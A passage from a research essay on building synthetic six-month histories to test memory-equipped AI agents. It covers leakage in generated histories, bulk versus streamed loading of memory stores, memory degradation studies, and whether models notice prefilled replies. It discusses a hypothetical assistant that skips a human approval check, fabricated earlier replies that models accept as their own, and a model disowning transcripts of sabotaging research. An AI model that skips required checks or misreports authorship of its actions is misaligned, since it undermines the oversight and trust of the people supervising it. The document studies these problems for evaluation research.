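| The generator wrote the decline into the history. | True here. It could also happen by accident, if a generator adds a decline to make the six months more interesting. |
| Language models continue patterns in their prompts. | The study of memory management found that agents copy records of similar tasks. Continuing a trend across records is a different matter, and that study did not test it. |
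| The assistant had the decline in its prompt when it skipped the check. | Researchers can find out from the retrieval log. Three or five records may not show any trend. |
| The assistant would therefore have skipped the check even if six months of real work would not have made it careless. | This follows if the other premises hold. |

The conclusion that the experiment provides no evidence that long use makes agents careless seems right, but the experiment can still answer a different question. An engineer who wants to know how a car stops on worn brakes can fit worn pads instead of driving for three years. This is a valid way to measure the effect of worn pads, although it can't show how long they take to wear out.

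The same distinction applies to the assistant:

P(careless after six months) = Σₛ P(s) × P(careless | s)

Here s stands for each memory store the assistant might have after six months. A synthetic history supplies one such store and lets researchers estimate P(careless | s). If the assistant skips the check 90 percent of the time with that store, but only one real deployment in a hundred produces such a store, the store adds 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. The experiment can show whether a safeguard, such as a note that repeats Dorota's rule, works once the records exist. It can't show how often real deployments produce such a store, what starts the decline, how quickly it develops, or whether a safeguard would prevent it.

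Even this limited result depends on how accurately the generator describes the store. A written decline may be too smooth, with a small lapse, then a bigger one, then a remark from Dorota, whereas real lapses might be scattered and draw no comment. Researchers could load the same emails in two orders, so that the assistant gets worse in one history and better in the other. They would have to make sure the assistant retrieves the same emails each time. If it behaves differently between the two histories, it is responding to the story as well as to the individual lapses.

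In a stronger design, the generator would write only Dorota's side, with months of rushed requests and thanks for quick replies, and the target agent would write its own responses. If the agent then started skipping checks, the generator would not have scripted that carelessness. The generator would still have chosen how much pressure Dorota applied, so the result would not show how often real agents become careless.

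### Writing without the ending

The most direct remedy for leakage is to write the history in chronological order, so that the model writing March is given January and February but nothing later. LoCoMo's session writers already receive only the events since the last session. But those events come from a timeline of causes and effects, so they can still fit together too neatly. Writing in order also makes contradictions more likely. A checker could correct the impossible ones, such as two birthdays for the same person, and leave the rest.

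It would also help to have one model decide what happens and a second write what Dorota says that day, using only what she knows at the time, so she could make plans that later fall through. The first model could also withhold some events from the second. If the second model never receives Dorota's order on Kettle Lane's website, the assistant won't hear about the order either, and its note will go out of date as it would in real use.

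A detailed plan can make a story less predictable, as can hiding the ending. Sui and colleagues gave a generator a plan that included what to withhold from the reader, which closed about half the gap with the *New Yorker* stories. But a plan that builds suspense would make an office log less realistic.

Abandoned threads are easier to add. A program can start a task, such as searching for a coffee machine, then randomly choose whether Dorota finishes it, drops it without comment, or deals with it without using the assistant. Realistic rates for each outcome would have to come from real logs.

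### Checking whether the beginning gives away the end

Researchers could test for leakage by checking whether early sessions predict later events better in synthetic histories than in real logs. The histories and logs would need to be of similar length and from similar users. A forecasting model would read the first two months of each and choose which of ten events happened in month five. The other nine events would come from other users with similar jobs. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. If the model were right 15 percent of the time for real logs and 40 percent for synthetic histories, the early synthetic sessions would probably contain too many clues about later events.

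The candidates should exclude recurring chores. Real users repeat themselves, so a weekly order in January helps predict an order in May, and that alone could make a real log look more predictable. The forecaster should also get the same kind of information about both sets of users. Giving it the generator's persona for synthetic users but a summary of the logs for real ones could bias the comparison in much the same way as Sap and colleagues' topics. The forecaster should come from a different model family than the generator, in case models predict their own plots more easily.

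The aim is to match the score for real logs. A lower score isn't always better, because a history of unrelated events would score about 10 percent too. A developer with private logs could run the forecasts and publish only the two percentages.

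## Loading a history at once and accumulating it over time

The way researchers load a finished history into the memory store can change what the agent later retrieves. In bulk loading, a program writes the whole history into the store in one operation. In streamed loading, the agent's own memory-writing process receives the sessions one at a time and in order, as it would in real use. Bulk loading Dorota's 130 sessions might take a few minutes. Streaming them usually takes at least one model call per session, and the calls have to run one after another because each works on the notes left by earlier sessions.

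### What a store gains through use

Depending on the system, a store that an agent has used for six months may hold not only the text of its records but also links between them, a count of how often a search has returned each one, and the time of the last such search. The system will also have merged, revised and deleted many records over those months.

| What use adds | If a program writes the records straight into the store | If the sessions stream through the memory system |
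|---|---|---|
| Order of updates | Missing, apart from any dates that the program copies in | Present |
| Merged and deleted notes | Only the notes that the generator wrote | Present, with the system's own mistakes |
| Links between records | Blank, unless the generator invents them | Present |
| Access counts | Zero for every record | Mostly zero |
| Last-access times | Blank, or the same for every record | Mostly the time of writing |

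Streaming leaves the last two rows mostly empty because it only writes to the store. In real use, the agent also reads from the store whenever Dorota asks for something. A researcher could fill this gap by running a search for each of her old messages, with the system's clock set to the message's date, and recording which records come back. This would take little compute, since it needs embeddings but no replies from the agent. The results would only approximate real use, because many agents word their own searches.

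A loader may also stamp every record with the time of loading. The notes on Farrow's, Olive & Rye and Kettle Lane then all date from the same minute, and an agent that trusts the newest record can't tell which caterer is current unless the text of the notes includes the dates.

### How past use affects a search

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, described a widely copied way to make a search depend on past use. They built simulated characters that keep a record of what happens to them. When a character needs to remember something, each record gets a score,

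score = α_rec · recency + α_imp · importance + α_rel · relevance

and the records with the highest scores go into the prompt. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and the query. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by a language model. In *Generative Agents*, recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours since the last access. The system rescales each of the three to run from 0 to 1 across the store before it adds them. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of memory systems, the released version sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

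At this rate, the recency score halves about every six days, and a record that the agent hasn't used for a month scores 0.03. In a six-month history, an old record can therefore have a high recency score only if the agent has used it lately.

Suppose that on Friday 8 May, three days after Paul set his £150 limit, Dorota's assistant asked him to approve an order. It looked up the record of that request on Monday 6 July while arranging the partners' lunch. On Tuesday 7 July, Dorota asks it to order breakfast for a client visit. Two other records could go in the prompt instead. One is an order from 12 January, which needed no approval because the limit didn't exist yet. The other is a question from Friday 3 July about Kettle Lane's menu. The assistant hasn't used either since.

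| Record | Importance plus relevance | Score with real access times | Score with last access set to creation date | Score with last access set to loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request, 8 May | 1.40 | **2.29** | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Order without approval, 12 January | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 | **2.45** |
| Menu question, 3 July | 1.00 | 1.62 | **1.62** | 2.00 |

Changing the last-access times can change which record comes first, even when the text of the records stays the same. The approval request is 60 days old, but the assistant used it yesterday, so its recency is 0.89 and it comes first. If the loader sets each record's last access to its creation date, the request's recency drops to 0.0007 and the menu question comes first. If the loader sets every record's last access to the time of loading, every recency is 1.0 and the January order comes first. An assistant that copies the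 January order will order breakfast without asking Paul.

The figures for importance and relevance are invented, and the table omits the rescaling, which would barely change the first two sets of scores. When every record has the same recency, the rescaling formula divides zero by zero, so the software needs a special rule. If that rule gives every record the same value, recency doesn't affect the ranking.

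LangChain, a software library for building agents, uses similar information. One of its retrievers adds a decaying recency term to the similarity score. According to a copy of its documentation at blob42.xyz, the decay runs from a record's last access rather than its creation, so frequently used records stay "fresh".

MemoryBank, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2024, also takes account of how often the agent has recalled a record. It models retention as

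R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the time since the last recall and S is the strength of the memory. S starts at 1, and each recall raises it by 1 and resets t to zero. Measure t in days, and take a record that the agent has recalled nine times, most recently five days ago. Its retention is e^(−5/10), or 0.61. If a loader copies the date of the last recall but leaves the count blank, S is 1 and retention is e^(−5), or 0.007.

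Usage can also determine which records survive. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework that prunes or archives a record once its score exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ) falls below a threshold, where Δτ is the time since the last successful retrieval, and η and κ set the speed and shape of the decay. The framework is conceptual, but the effect of such a rule on a bulk-loaded history would depend on which date the loader used as the last retrieval. If it used creation dates, the first clean-up might remove most of the history, including records that a working agent would have kept in regular use. If it used the time of loading, the first clean-up would remove nothing, and unused records from January would be kept as long as those from July.

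In A-Mem (Xu et al., 2025), new notes can change old ones. When a note arrives, the system finds the most similar existing notes. A model then decides which of them to link to the new one, and whether to rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions. For example, it might rewrite the description of the January note about Farrow's to mention the late delivery in March. A program that writes notes straight into the database leaves out these links and revisions. Streaming produces them, but the result depends on the order of the sessions, because each note can be changed only by notes that arrive after it.

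### The same episodes, consolidated once or many times

The loading schedule also affects what the notes contain. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the same past episodes in two ways. In one, the model wrote its lessons from the whole collection in a single pass, similar to loading a history in bulk and consolidating it once. In the other, it updated the lessons after each episode or small batch. At test time the agent had all the lessons in its prompt, so differences in retrieval can't explain the results.

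In ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, showed it the puzzles with their correct solutions, had it write lessons, and tested it on the same puzzles again. When it wrote lessons from the whole set, it still solved 18 of the 19 after 50 rounds of rewriting. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

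Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-5.4 failed on 54 percent of these puzzles, but that is roughly the share it still solved. It failed on 9 of 19, or 47 percent, and elsewhere in the paper they give the failure rate as 46 percent.

They then repeated the experiment ten times and added a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

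| Test | No memory | One pass | Streamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 puzzles, first experiment | 100% | 95% | 53% |
| 19 puzzles, average of ten runs | – | 70.0% | 55.8% |
| 33 puzzles, average of ten runs | 58.5% | – | 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, 38.5% after ten |

The advantage of a single pass through the puzzles shrank from 42 percentage points to 14, with standard deviations of seven to eight points. Some of the original fall from 100 percent was probably luck. GPT-5.4 had already solved all 19 puzzles, but a model that solves a puzzle once won't always solve it again, as the average of 58.5 percent on the larger set shows. On that set, one pass barely changed the average, and ten passes lowered it by 20 points.

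The memory hurt performance on some puzzles more than the averages suggest. After one pass, GPT-5.4 failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs. If it solved a puzzle half the time, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row, so luck can't account for 11 such puzzles.

In one run, for example, the memory held a single lesson after ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. On a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one color, GPT-5.4 followed this lesson and returned an empty grid. Without the memory, it solved the puzzle in a few lines of code. Lessons also lost the conditions on when they applied. In the same way, repeated rewriting might turn "Paul approves orders over £150" into "Paul approves orders", and Dorota's assistant would start asking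 him to approve a £20 cake.

### Household chores, shopping and repeated tasks

The other tests used simulated environments. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores by typing commands, agents using streamed lessons scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents using lessons from a single pass over the same episodes.

A longer ALFWorld run tracked the decline. GPT-5.4 first wrote ten lessons from 768 successful episodes. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, then rewrote the memory 200 times, using six more episodes each time. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test chores with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones, and 19 without memory. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons began by telling the agent to use the desk lamp, which helps with only 8 of the 48 chores. Because a weaker model did the rewriting, this run doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. It resembles what might happen if a developer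 built a memory store with a strong model and maintained it with a cheap one.

In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate fell from 0.64 with lessons from 8 episodes to 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the hundredth update. Tests using the same history can therefore show either that memory helps or that it doesn't, depending on how many updates the agent has made by the time of the test.

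Repetition caused a different fault. When Zhang and colleagues kept giving the model puzzles from one family, it still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. In another run, GPT-5-mini rewrote its lesson about a single puzzle 50 times, and the wording changed from the object of "max size" to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which could mean almost anything a program can count.

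Dorota's 42 client emails are a narrow stream of this kind. If the effect carries over to office work, the routine records that make a history realistic could also degrade its notes during streamed loading. A thin history leaves out these records, so researchers who used one would miss both the repetition and some of the damage to the notes.

Updates that mixed several kinds of task also produced worse lessons than updates that covered only one. This matters for an office assistant, which may handle emails, room bookings and orders in a single day.

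### Which part of the update does the harm

To find the cause of the decline, Zhang and colleagues streamed ARC-AGI puzzles one at a time and restricted what the model could do at each update. They measured accuracy on 50 other puzzles after 400 updates.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
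| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original puzzles and solutions, without lessons | 76.6% |

Accuracy without any memory was 38.6 percent, so the rewritten lessons had little value after 400 updates. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but their figures don't clearly support this ranking. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by only 7 points, about the standard deviation of the 43.2 percent figure, and hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. Deletion helped, perhaps because it removed bad lessons before they could influence new ones. With batches of eight puzzles, hiding the old lessons made accuracy slightly worse at the checkpoints they could measure, so the cause of the damage may depend on how often the model updates its memory.

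After 400 puzzles with forced consolidation, accuracy rose with batch size, from 43.2 percent with one puzzle per update to 47.8 percent with eight and 59.0 percent with 32. Streaming and bulk loading are therefore two ends of a range. A researcher who loads Dorota's history a month at a time to save money will probably get notes somewhere between what the two methods would produce.

### Keeping the episodes

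If consolidation causes the harm, an agent that keeps its episodes should avoid that harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting the episodes in the prompt. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52 percent of chores without memory, between 57 and 75 percent with three published systems that distil lessons, and 91 percent with all the episodes. These episodes were already short summaries, one for each past attempt, so a single round of summarising did little harm there.

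The results were less consistent on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the best lesson-writing system completed 74 percent of tasks, compared with 70 percent for the best selection of episodes. Six months of sessions also may not fit in a prompt, so an agent that keeps everything may have to search for the right ones, which brings back the problems of ranking and crowding.

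Agents that could choose to keep, delete or consolidate episodes kept most of them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that these agents were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate, but their ten repeat runs show no consistent advantage. After 400 puzzles, the agents with a choice scored 49.0, 39.8 and 55.4 percent with the three batch sizes, compared with 43.2, 47.8 and 59.0 percent for the agents that had to consolidate. The difference may depend on whether the solver could read the stored episodes, because it did no better with the lessons alone than with no memory.

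Performance also declined for stronger agents with full control of their memory. Zhang and colleagues used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let each model inspect, revise and delete its notes freely.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

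Each score covers 50 puzzles, so the best score among several checkpoints is partly luck, and measuring from it exaggerates the later fall. Comparing final scores with the scores without memory avoids this problem. On that comparison, two models finished ten points lower, one finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points ahead.

These findings seem to conflict with Zou's experiment, in which nightly rewriting helped the agent a great deal. But Zou's agent rewrote its memory only ten times, each time from a whole day's transcript, and the experiment compared this with a store that had dropped the older turns. Zhang and colleagues also found that memory often helped at first. Dorota's 130 working days would mean 130 nightly rewrites, and nobody knows after how many an office assistant's notes would start to get worse.

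For a store that consolidates, loading a history in one pass can produce cleaner notes than real use would. An agent loaded this way might do better in July than one that had worked since January, which would lead researchers to underestimate the harm from long use. For an append-only store without usage metadata, the schedule may hardly matter as long as the loader copies in the right dates, because the store ends up with the same records either way. These experiments tested puzzles, chores and shopping, so they don't show whether repeated consolidation changes an agent's values, manner or readiness to refuse a request. They also don't show whether it matters who wrote the agent's turns, because both schedules used the same episodes.

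### How stores change over fifty sessions

AgingBench, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, measures what happens to a store as sessions stream through it. A timeline in its main experiments has 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. Every fact in the main recall test appears in the first eight sessions, so any later loss comes from what the system does afterwards. Zhu and colleagues tested the agents at ten points from session 8 to session 50, and divided the losses into four kinds:

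- *Compression* is the share of facts that are no longer in the store at session 50.
- *Interference* is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still in the store.
- *Revision* is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an outdated value.
- *Maintenance* is the extra share of stored facts that disappear after a developer replaces the model that manages the memory.

The table gives results for five of the ten memory systems. The first number in each cell is for GPT-4o-mini and the second for GPT-6-luna, both in percentage points.

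| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search over the raw history | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| A-Mem | 0 / 0 | 48 / 36 | 72 / 74 | 0 / 0 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 10 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 87 / 35 | −1 / 1 |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 | −21 / 18 |
| A memory that repeatedly consolidates itself | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 | 7 / −1 |

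No system does best on all four. The first two keep every fact but often return the wrong one, or an old value of the right one. The self-consolidating memory rarely gives an outdated value with GPT-6-luna, but it loses nearly all the facts that never changed.

A newer model helped greatly when it managed its own notes, cutting the missing facts from 76 to 9 percent. It didn't fix the self-consolidating memory, which with Claude Haiku 5.5 answered about 91 percent of fact questions correctly at session 8 and 8 percent at session 50. The later sessions caused this drop, which agrees with the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. However, this memory also has a word limit. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a single pass over all 50 sessions, which under the same limit might drop many of the same facts.

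Plain search never rewrites its records, yet its accuracy on facts fell by 37 points with both models because similar records displaced the right ones in the results. Loading the same 50 sessions at once would store the same similar records, so it should produce nearly the same drop. A researcher who studies this kind of store can probably skip streaming and put the effort into making realistic near-duplicates.

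These losses are easy to miss. With plain search and GPT-4o-mini, the agent rarely answered "I don't know". As the history grew, it more often gave another person's information, such as an uncle's library card number instead of the user's. The test instructions were to give only a name or number, which discouraged the agent from expressing uncertainty.

The questions seem sound. A strong model with the whole history in its prompt answered 99 percent of them correctly, and a separate check flagged 3.7 percent as possibly flawed. But the histories are synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that they match the full range of real use. AgingBench shows how memory systems respond to a controlled stream of sessions, but not how fast a deployed agent's store degrades over a given number of months.

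### Finding the stage that fails

Zhu and colleagues also worked out where in the memory system each error arose. They asked the same questions under three conditions. In the first, with accuracy A₁, the agent worked normally. In the second, with accuracy A₂, a program found the relevant items in the agent's own store, along with any competing values. In the third, with accuracy A₃, the program took the relevant passages from the original history instead. The errors then divide into

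retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

error in use = 1 − A₃

Suppose Dorota's assistant answers 50 percent of questions correctly on its own, 60 percent when a program searches its store, and 95 percent when given the original passages. Then 10 points of error come from retrieving memories, 35 from writing them, and 5 from using the information. When memories sit entirely in the prompt, there is no search to replace, so Zhu and colleagues checked whether the right value was still in the text.

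The same method could show why a bulk-loaded store behaves differently from a streamed one. The cause is probably in the notes if the writing errors differ, while missing links or access times are more likely causes if only the retrieval errors differ. Zhu and colleagues say the method indicates which stage is faulty but not exactly why, because the stages can affect one another.

### When the model changes partway through

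A developer could replace the model behind an agent's memory within six months. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared each run with one that kept the original. The systems that search a stored archive lost almost nothing. In some of the systems that rewrite their memories, the memory changed a great deal, and a newer model didn't always preserve more.

When GPT-6-luna took over notes that GPT-4o-mini had managed, 21 percentage points more of the stored facts survived to session 50. With the opposite swap, 18 points fewer survived. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a self-consolidating memory from Claude Haiku 4.5, it lost 64 points more than the older model would have. Results varied widely between timelines, with a standard deviation of 30 points for the first swap.

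When a generator writes all the notes at once, the notes from January to July all have the same author. Researchers who stream a history can switch the memory-writing model at the date of a real upgrade. With bulk loading, they would have to load the history up to that date, have the new model rewrite the notes, and then stream or consolidate the rest.

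## Whether an agent treats a supplied history as its own

Even if a loader gets every date and note right, the target agent still reads replies that another model wrote under its name. In Dorota's generated history, for example, her assistant sends a client email on 20 February without showing it to her first, then reports "All sorted!" The target agent never sent that email and might never use that phrase.

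When a supplied history contains a reply the agent didn't write, researchers can ask whether the agent can tell, whether it says so without being asked, and whether the reply makes it behave differently than one of its own would. The answers may not match, because an agent could identify the reply as someone else's and copy it anyway. It could also accept the reply as its own and still behave differently, because the reply contains something it wouldn't have said.

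### Memory systems on another model's conversations

The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from AMemGym. Cheng and colleagues tested ten memory systems, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, in two ways. In the on-policy test, each system held its own conversations with the simulated user. In the off-policy test, it built its memory from conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with the same user. They then scored the answers to the same questions as

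memory score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (accuracy with the facts supplied − accuracy from guessing)

so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect memory. Seven of the ten systems are versions of one design, in which a model extracts notes and an embedding search retrieves them.

| Memory system | Own conversations | GPT-4.1's conversations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes, default settings | 0.291 | 0.253 | 1st to 4th |
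| Same, keeping 8 recent messages in the prompt instead of 4 | 0.278 | 0.271 | 2nd in both |
| Same, retrieving 10 notes instead of 30 | 0.275 | 0.273 | 3rd to 1st |
| Same, updating half as often | 0.262 | 0.229 | 4th to 7th |
| Same, keeping no recent messages | 0.261 | 0.262 | 5th to 3rd |
| Same, retrieving 50 notes | 0.251 | 0.248 | 6th to 5th |
| Same, updating a quarter as often | 0.233 | 0.221 | 7th to 8th |
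| Search over the raw conversation | 0.227 | 0.241 | 8th to 6th |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 0.203 | 0.198 | 9th to 10th |
| Notes kept in the prompt | 0.172 | 0.199 | 10th to 9th |

Nine of the ten systems change rank between the two tests. A developer deciding how many notes to retrieve would choose 30 based on the first test and 10 based on the second. Some conclusions carry over, since more frequent updates help in both tests.

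Seven systems scored lower on GPT-4.1's conversations and three scored higher, so researchers can't correct an off-policy result by adding a fixed amount. The gap between the best and worst systems also shrank, from 0.119 to 0.075.

Cheng and colleagues ran the same comparison on eight models without a separate memory system, and only two changed rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from third to fifth, and GPT-4.1 rose from fifth to third, although its own score couldn't change because the off-policy conversations were its own. The researchers suggest that plain models hold more similar conversations than memory systems do. However, the plain models' scores changed slightly more on average, by 0.018 compared with 0.014 for the memory systems, although Flash-Lite alone accounts for nearly half of the plain models' average. The plain models' scores are also further apart, so it takes a bigger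 change to reorder them.

Cheng and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison, which used 20 simulated users, so the smallest differences may be noise. The two tests also differ in more than who wrote the replies, because simulated users respond to what the assistant says and may reveal different details to different assistants. The changes in rank show that the source of a conversation can matter, but they don't show that any system recognised that the replies weren't its own.

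Supplied conversations are common in memory benchmarks. In *MemoryBench* (2025), for instance, Qwen3-32B has to learn from dialogues in which the smaller Qwen3-8B generated the assistant's replies.

### Fabricating a model's earlier reply

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, directly tested whether models recognize a prefill, which is text that someone else places in a model's side of a conversation. A model may back away from a harmful prefill because of the harm, without noticing that the text came from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues therefore used low-stakes questions on which a model might have a steady preference.

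GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether a model would choose indie or blockbuster games. Each model answered seven wordings of every question, and the researchers kept the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers then inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. The complete reply is the closest to a synthetic history. In that case, the model received the question, a reply that chose, say, blockbusters, and a user message asking for one final answer. The researchers counted it as *resistance* if the model's final answer differed from the inserted choice. They then asked the model whether it had written all its earlier replies, and counted it as *detection* if it said it hadn't.

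These are the approximate results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the fabricated reply contradicted its usual choice:

| | Left the fabricated choice | Kept the fabricated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it hadn't written everything | 5% | 4% |
| Said that it had written everything | 28% | 63% |

In about two-thirds of cases, the model stood by a fabricated choice that it had rejected seven times out of seven. In more than a quarter, it changed the choice but still treated the fabricated reply as its own. In one example, it switched from a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden and explained that its first answer, which it had never given, had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

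Opus 4.5 never disowned a genuine reply in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 4.0 percent of its genuine replies, and Gemini 3 Flash disowned 7.9 percent of its answers in the test that tampered with reasoning. The other models' rates were mostly at or near zero.

The wording of the follow-up question strongly affects the results. Wang and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of foreign replies a model says it didn't write and the share of its own replies it says it did. Guessing scores 50 percent. When tested on complete earlier replies, Opus 4.5 scored near 50 percent on the standard question, but 69 to 72 percent when it could reason first or when the question explained how such tampering works.

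Warning Opus 4.5 in advance made it resist more of the fabricated replies, but it also departed from its own genuine earlier replies 12 percent of the time, up from 1 percent. Telling an agent that parts of its history may be fake therefore changes the behaviour under study.

### Style affects detection, and preference affects resistance

In the main experiment, the tested model wrote the fabricated text itself, following instructions in a separate conversation, so the text was roughly in its own style. A synthetic history is usually in another model's style. Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the text while keeping its position and arguments, to separate the effects of style and content.

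For Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 9 percent to about 32 percent. A position contrary to Opus 4.5's preference multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.7 but the odds of resistance by 32. Another model's wording had little effect on resistance. In contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on the position and not at all on the wording.

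The figure of 32 partly reflects how Wang and colleagues define resistance. A model that ignored the inserted reply would count as resisting whenever the reply contradicted its preference, and never when the two agreed. Resistance may therefore measure how firmly a model holds a preference more than whether it recognises foreign text. In line with this reading, when they included questions that Opus 4.5 had answered less consistently, resistance was lower for the weaker preferences, but detection hardly changed.

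A generator can insert a lapse anywhere in Dorota's history, even where the target agent would almost certainly have shown her the email. In a lived history, the agent skips the check only in situations where it has some tendency to do so. An inserted lapse may therefore influence later behaviour less than a lived one. If so, a study that relied on inserted lapses would understate how carelessness builds up. This is an inference from questions about games and gardens, and nobody seems to have tested it on an agent with a memory store.

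Style is easier to fix than content. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer five of the target model's own replies to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection of fabricated earlier replies fell from 9 percent to zero. Resistance fell too, but by less. The generic voice that generators tend to share probably makes a history easier to detect, and imitation may hide it. But imitation doesn't ensure that the target agent would have made the decisions in the history. (Self-play does, because the agent makes them.)

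### What a model goes by when asked

Asking a model directly whether it wrote a transcript is also unreliable when the transcript is longer. Wang and colleagues showed six models records of coding tasks, some of them their own, and asked who had written the assistant's side. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim a record if the task had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every record, including most of its own successes.

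Formatting also misled models. The evaluation software had added tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them from disk. The tags were visible in the raw requests to the model but not in the software's transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing them changed its rate of attribution on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. A program that loads a synthetic history could easily leave similar traces, such as identifiers in the wrong format. Unless researchers check the raw prompt, they might mistake the agent's response to a stray tag for a response to the history.

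These errors also limit what can be concluded from Opus 4.5 disowning 88 percent of the transcripts that contained serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research. The researchers had no transcripts of the model actually behaving this way, so they couldn't tell how often it would also disown real misconduct.

Models very rarely mention tampering unless asked about it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 public conversations and replaced one of the assistant's replies in each, usually with another model's. Fourteen models then rated how likely it was that a given reply had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of rating a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in less than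 1 percent of cases.

An agent that carries on normally may still be able to tell that a supplied history is not its own. Agents do flag some foreign material, as Zou's agent did with the *Moby-Dick* passages.

The original replies in that experiment came from public datasets, so the tested models hadn't written them either. The experiment therefore shows whether a model can spot a reply that doesn't match the rest of a conversation, not whether it can recognise its own writing. If one generator writes a whole history, no reply stands out, but a mismatch could appear once the target agent adds its own sessions.

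GPT-4.1 mini, which ran all ten of Cheng and colleagues' memory systems, scored 0.34, so it found the replacements less suspicious than the originals. This suggests that the systems' rankings could change without the model deliberately recognizing foreign text, because a different conversation leads to different notes either way.

### How certain a model is after reading its own text

A model may also respond to its own text in ways that don't show up in its answers. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. The entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is the same sum as in the effective number of requests. Here it measures how uncertain the next token is, in units called nats. Suppose Dorota's assistant is about to name one of two possible caterers. If each has a probability of 50 percent, H is 0.69. At 90 and 10 percent, H is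 0.33, and at 98 and 2 percent, it is 0.10.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that this entropy is three to four times lower when a model reads its own output than when it reads text from elsewhere. That is about the difference between the last two cases. Some of the paper's comparisons vary more than who wrote the text. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, which differ from chat replies in many other ways.

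A stricter comparison used five models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 20 prompts and then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model had written the most predictable text, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The effect grew with model size. Models with around 2 billion weights were about as uncertain on their own text as on other models' text, while at around 70 billion the gap in uncertainty was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. The abstract claims the three- to fourfold difference for all size classes, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the smallest models. G. and Lindsey didn't test the largest current models, so it isn't known whether the gap keeps growing.

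Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. G. and Lindsey added one token at a time to a fixed text and measured how the model's entropy changed. They found roughly that

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The first term means that the model becomes less certain about what comes next after a surprising token and more certain after an unsurprising one. The sensitivity a was similar in every condition. But β was strongly negative at the start of a chat reply and near zero on web text, so in a chat reply the model becomes more certain even when each token is exactly as surprising as expected.

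This process doesn't require any record that the agent wrote the text. If a generator could predict the target agent's wording closely enough, the generated text might lower the agent's entropy in much the same way.

### A separate mechanism for saying so

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to report whether the beginning of its answer was a prefill. They used pairs of prompts, such as one asking the model to think of a food and one asking it to describe haggis. When the model can choose the food, it tends to settle on one before it writes the first word, so a prefill about haggis may conflict with its choice.

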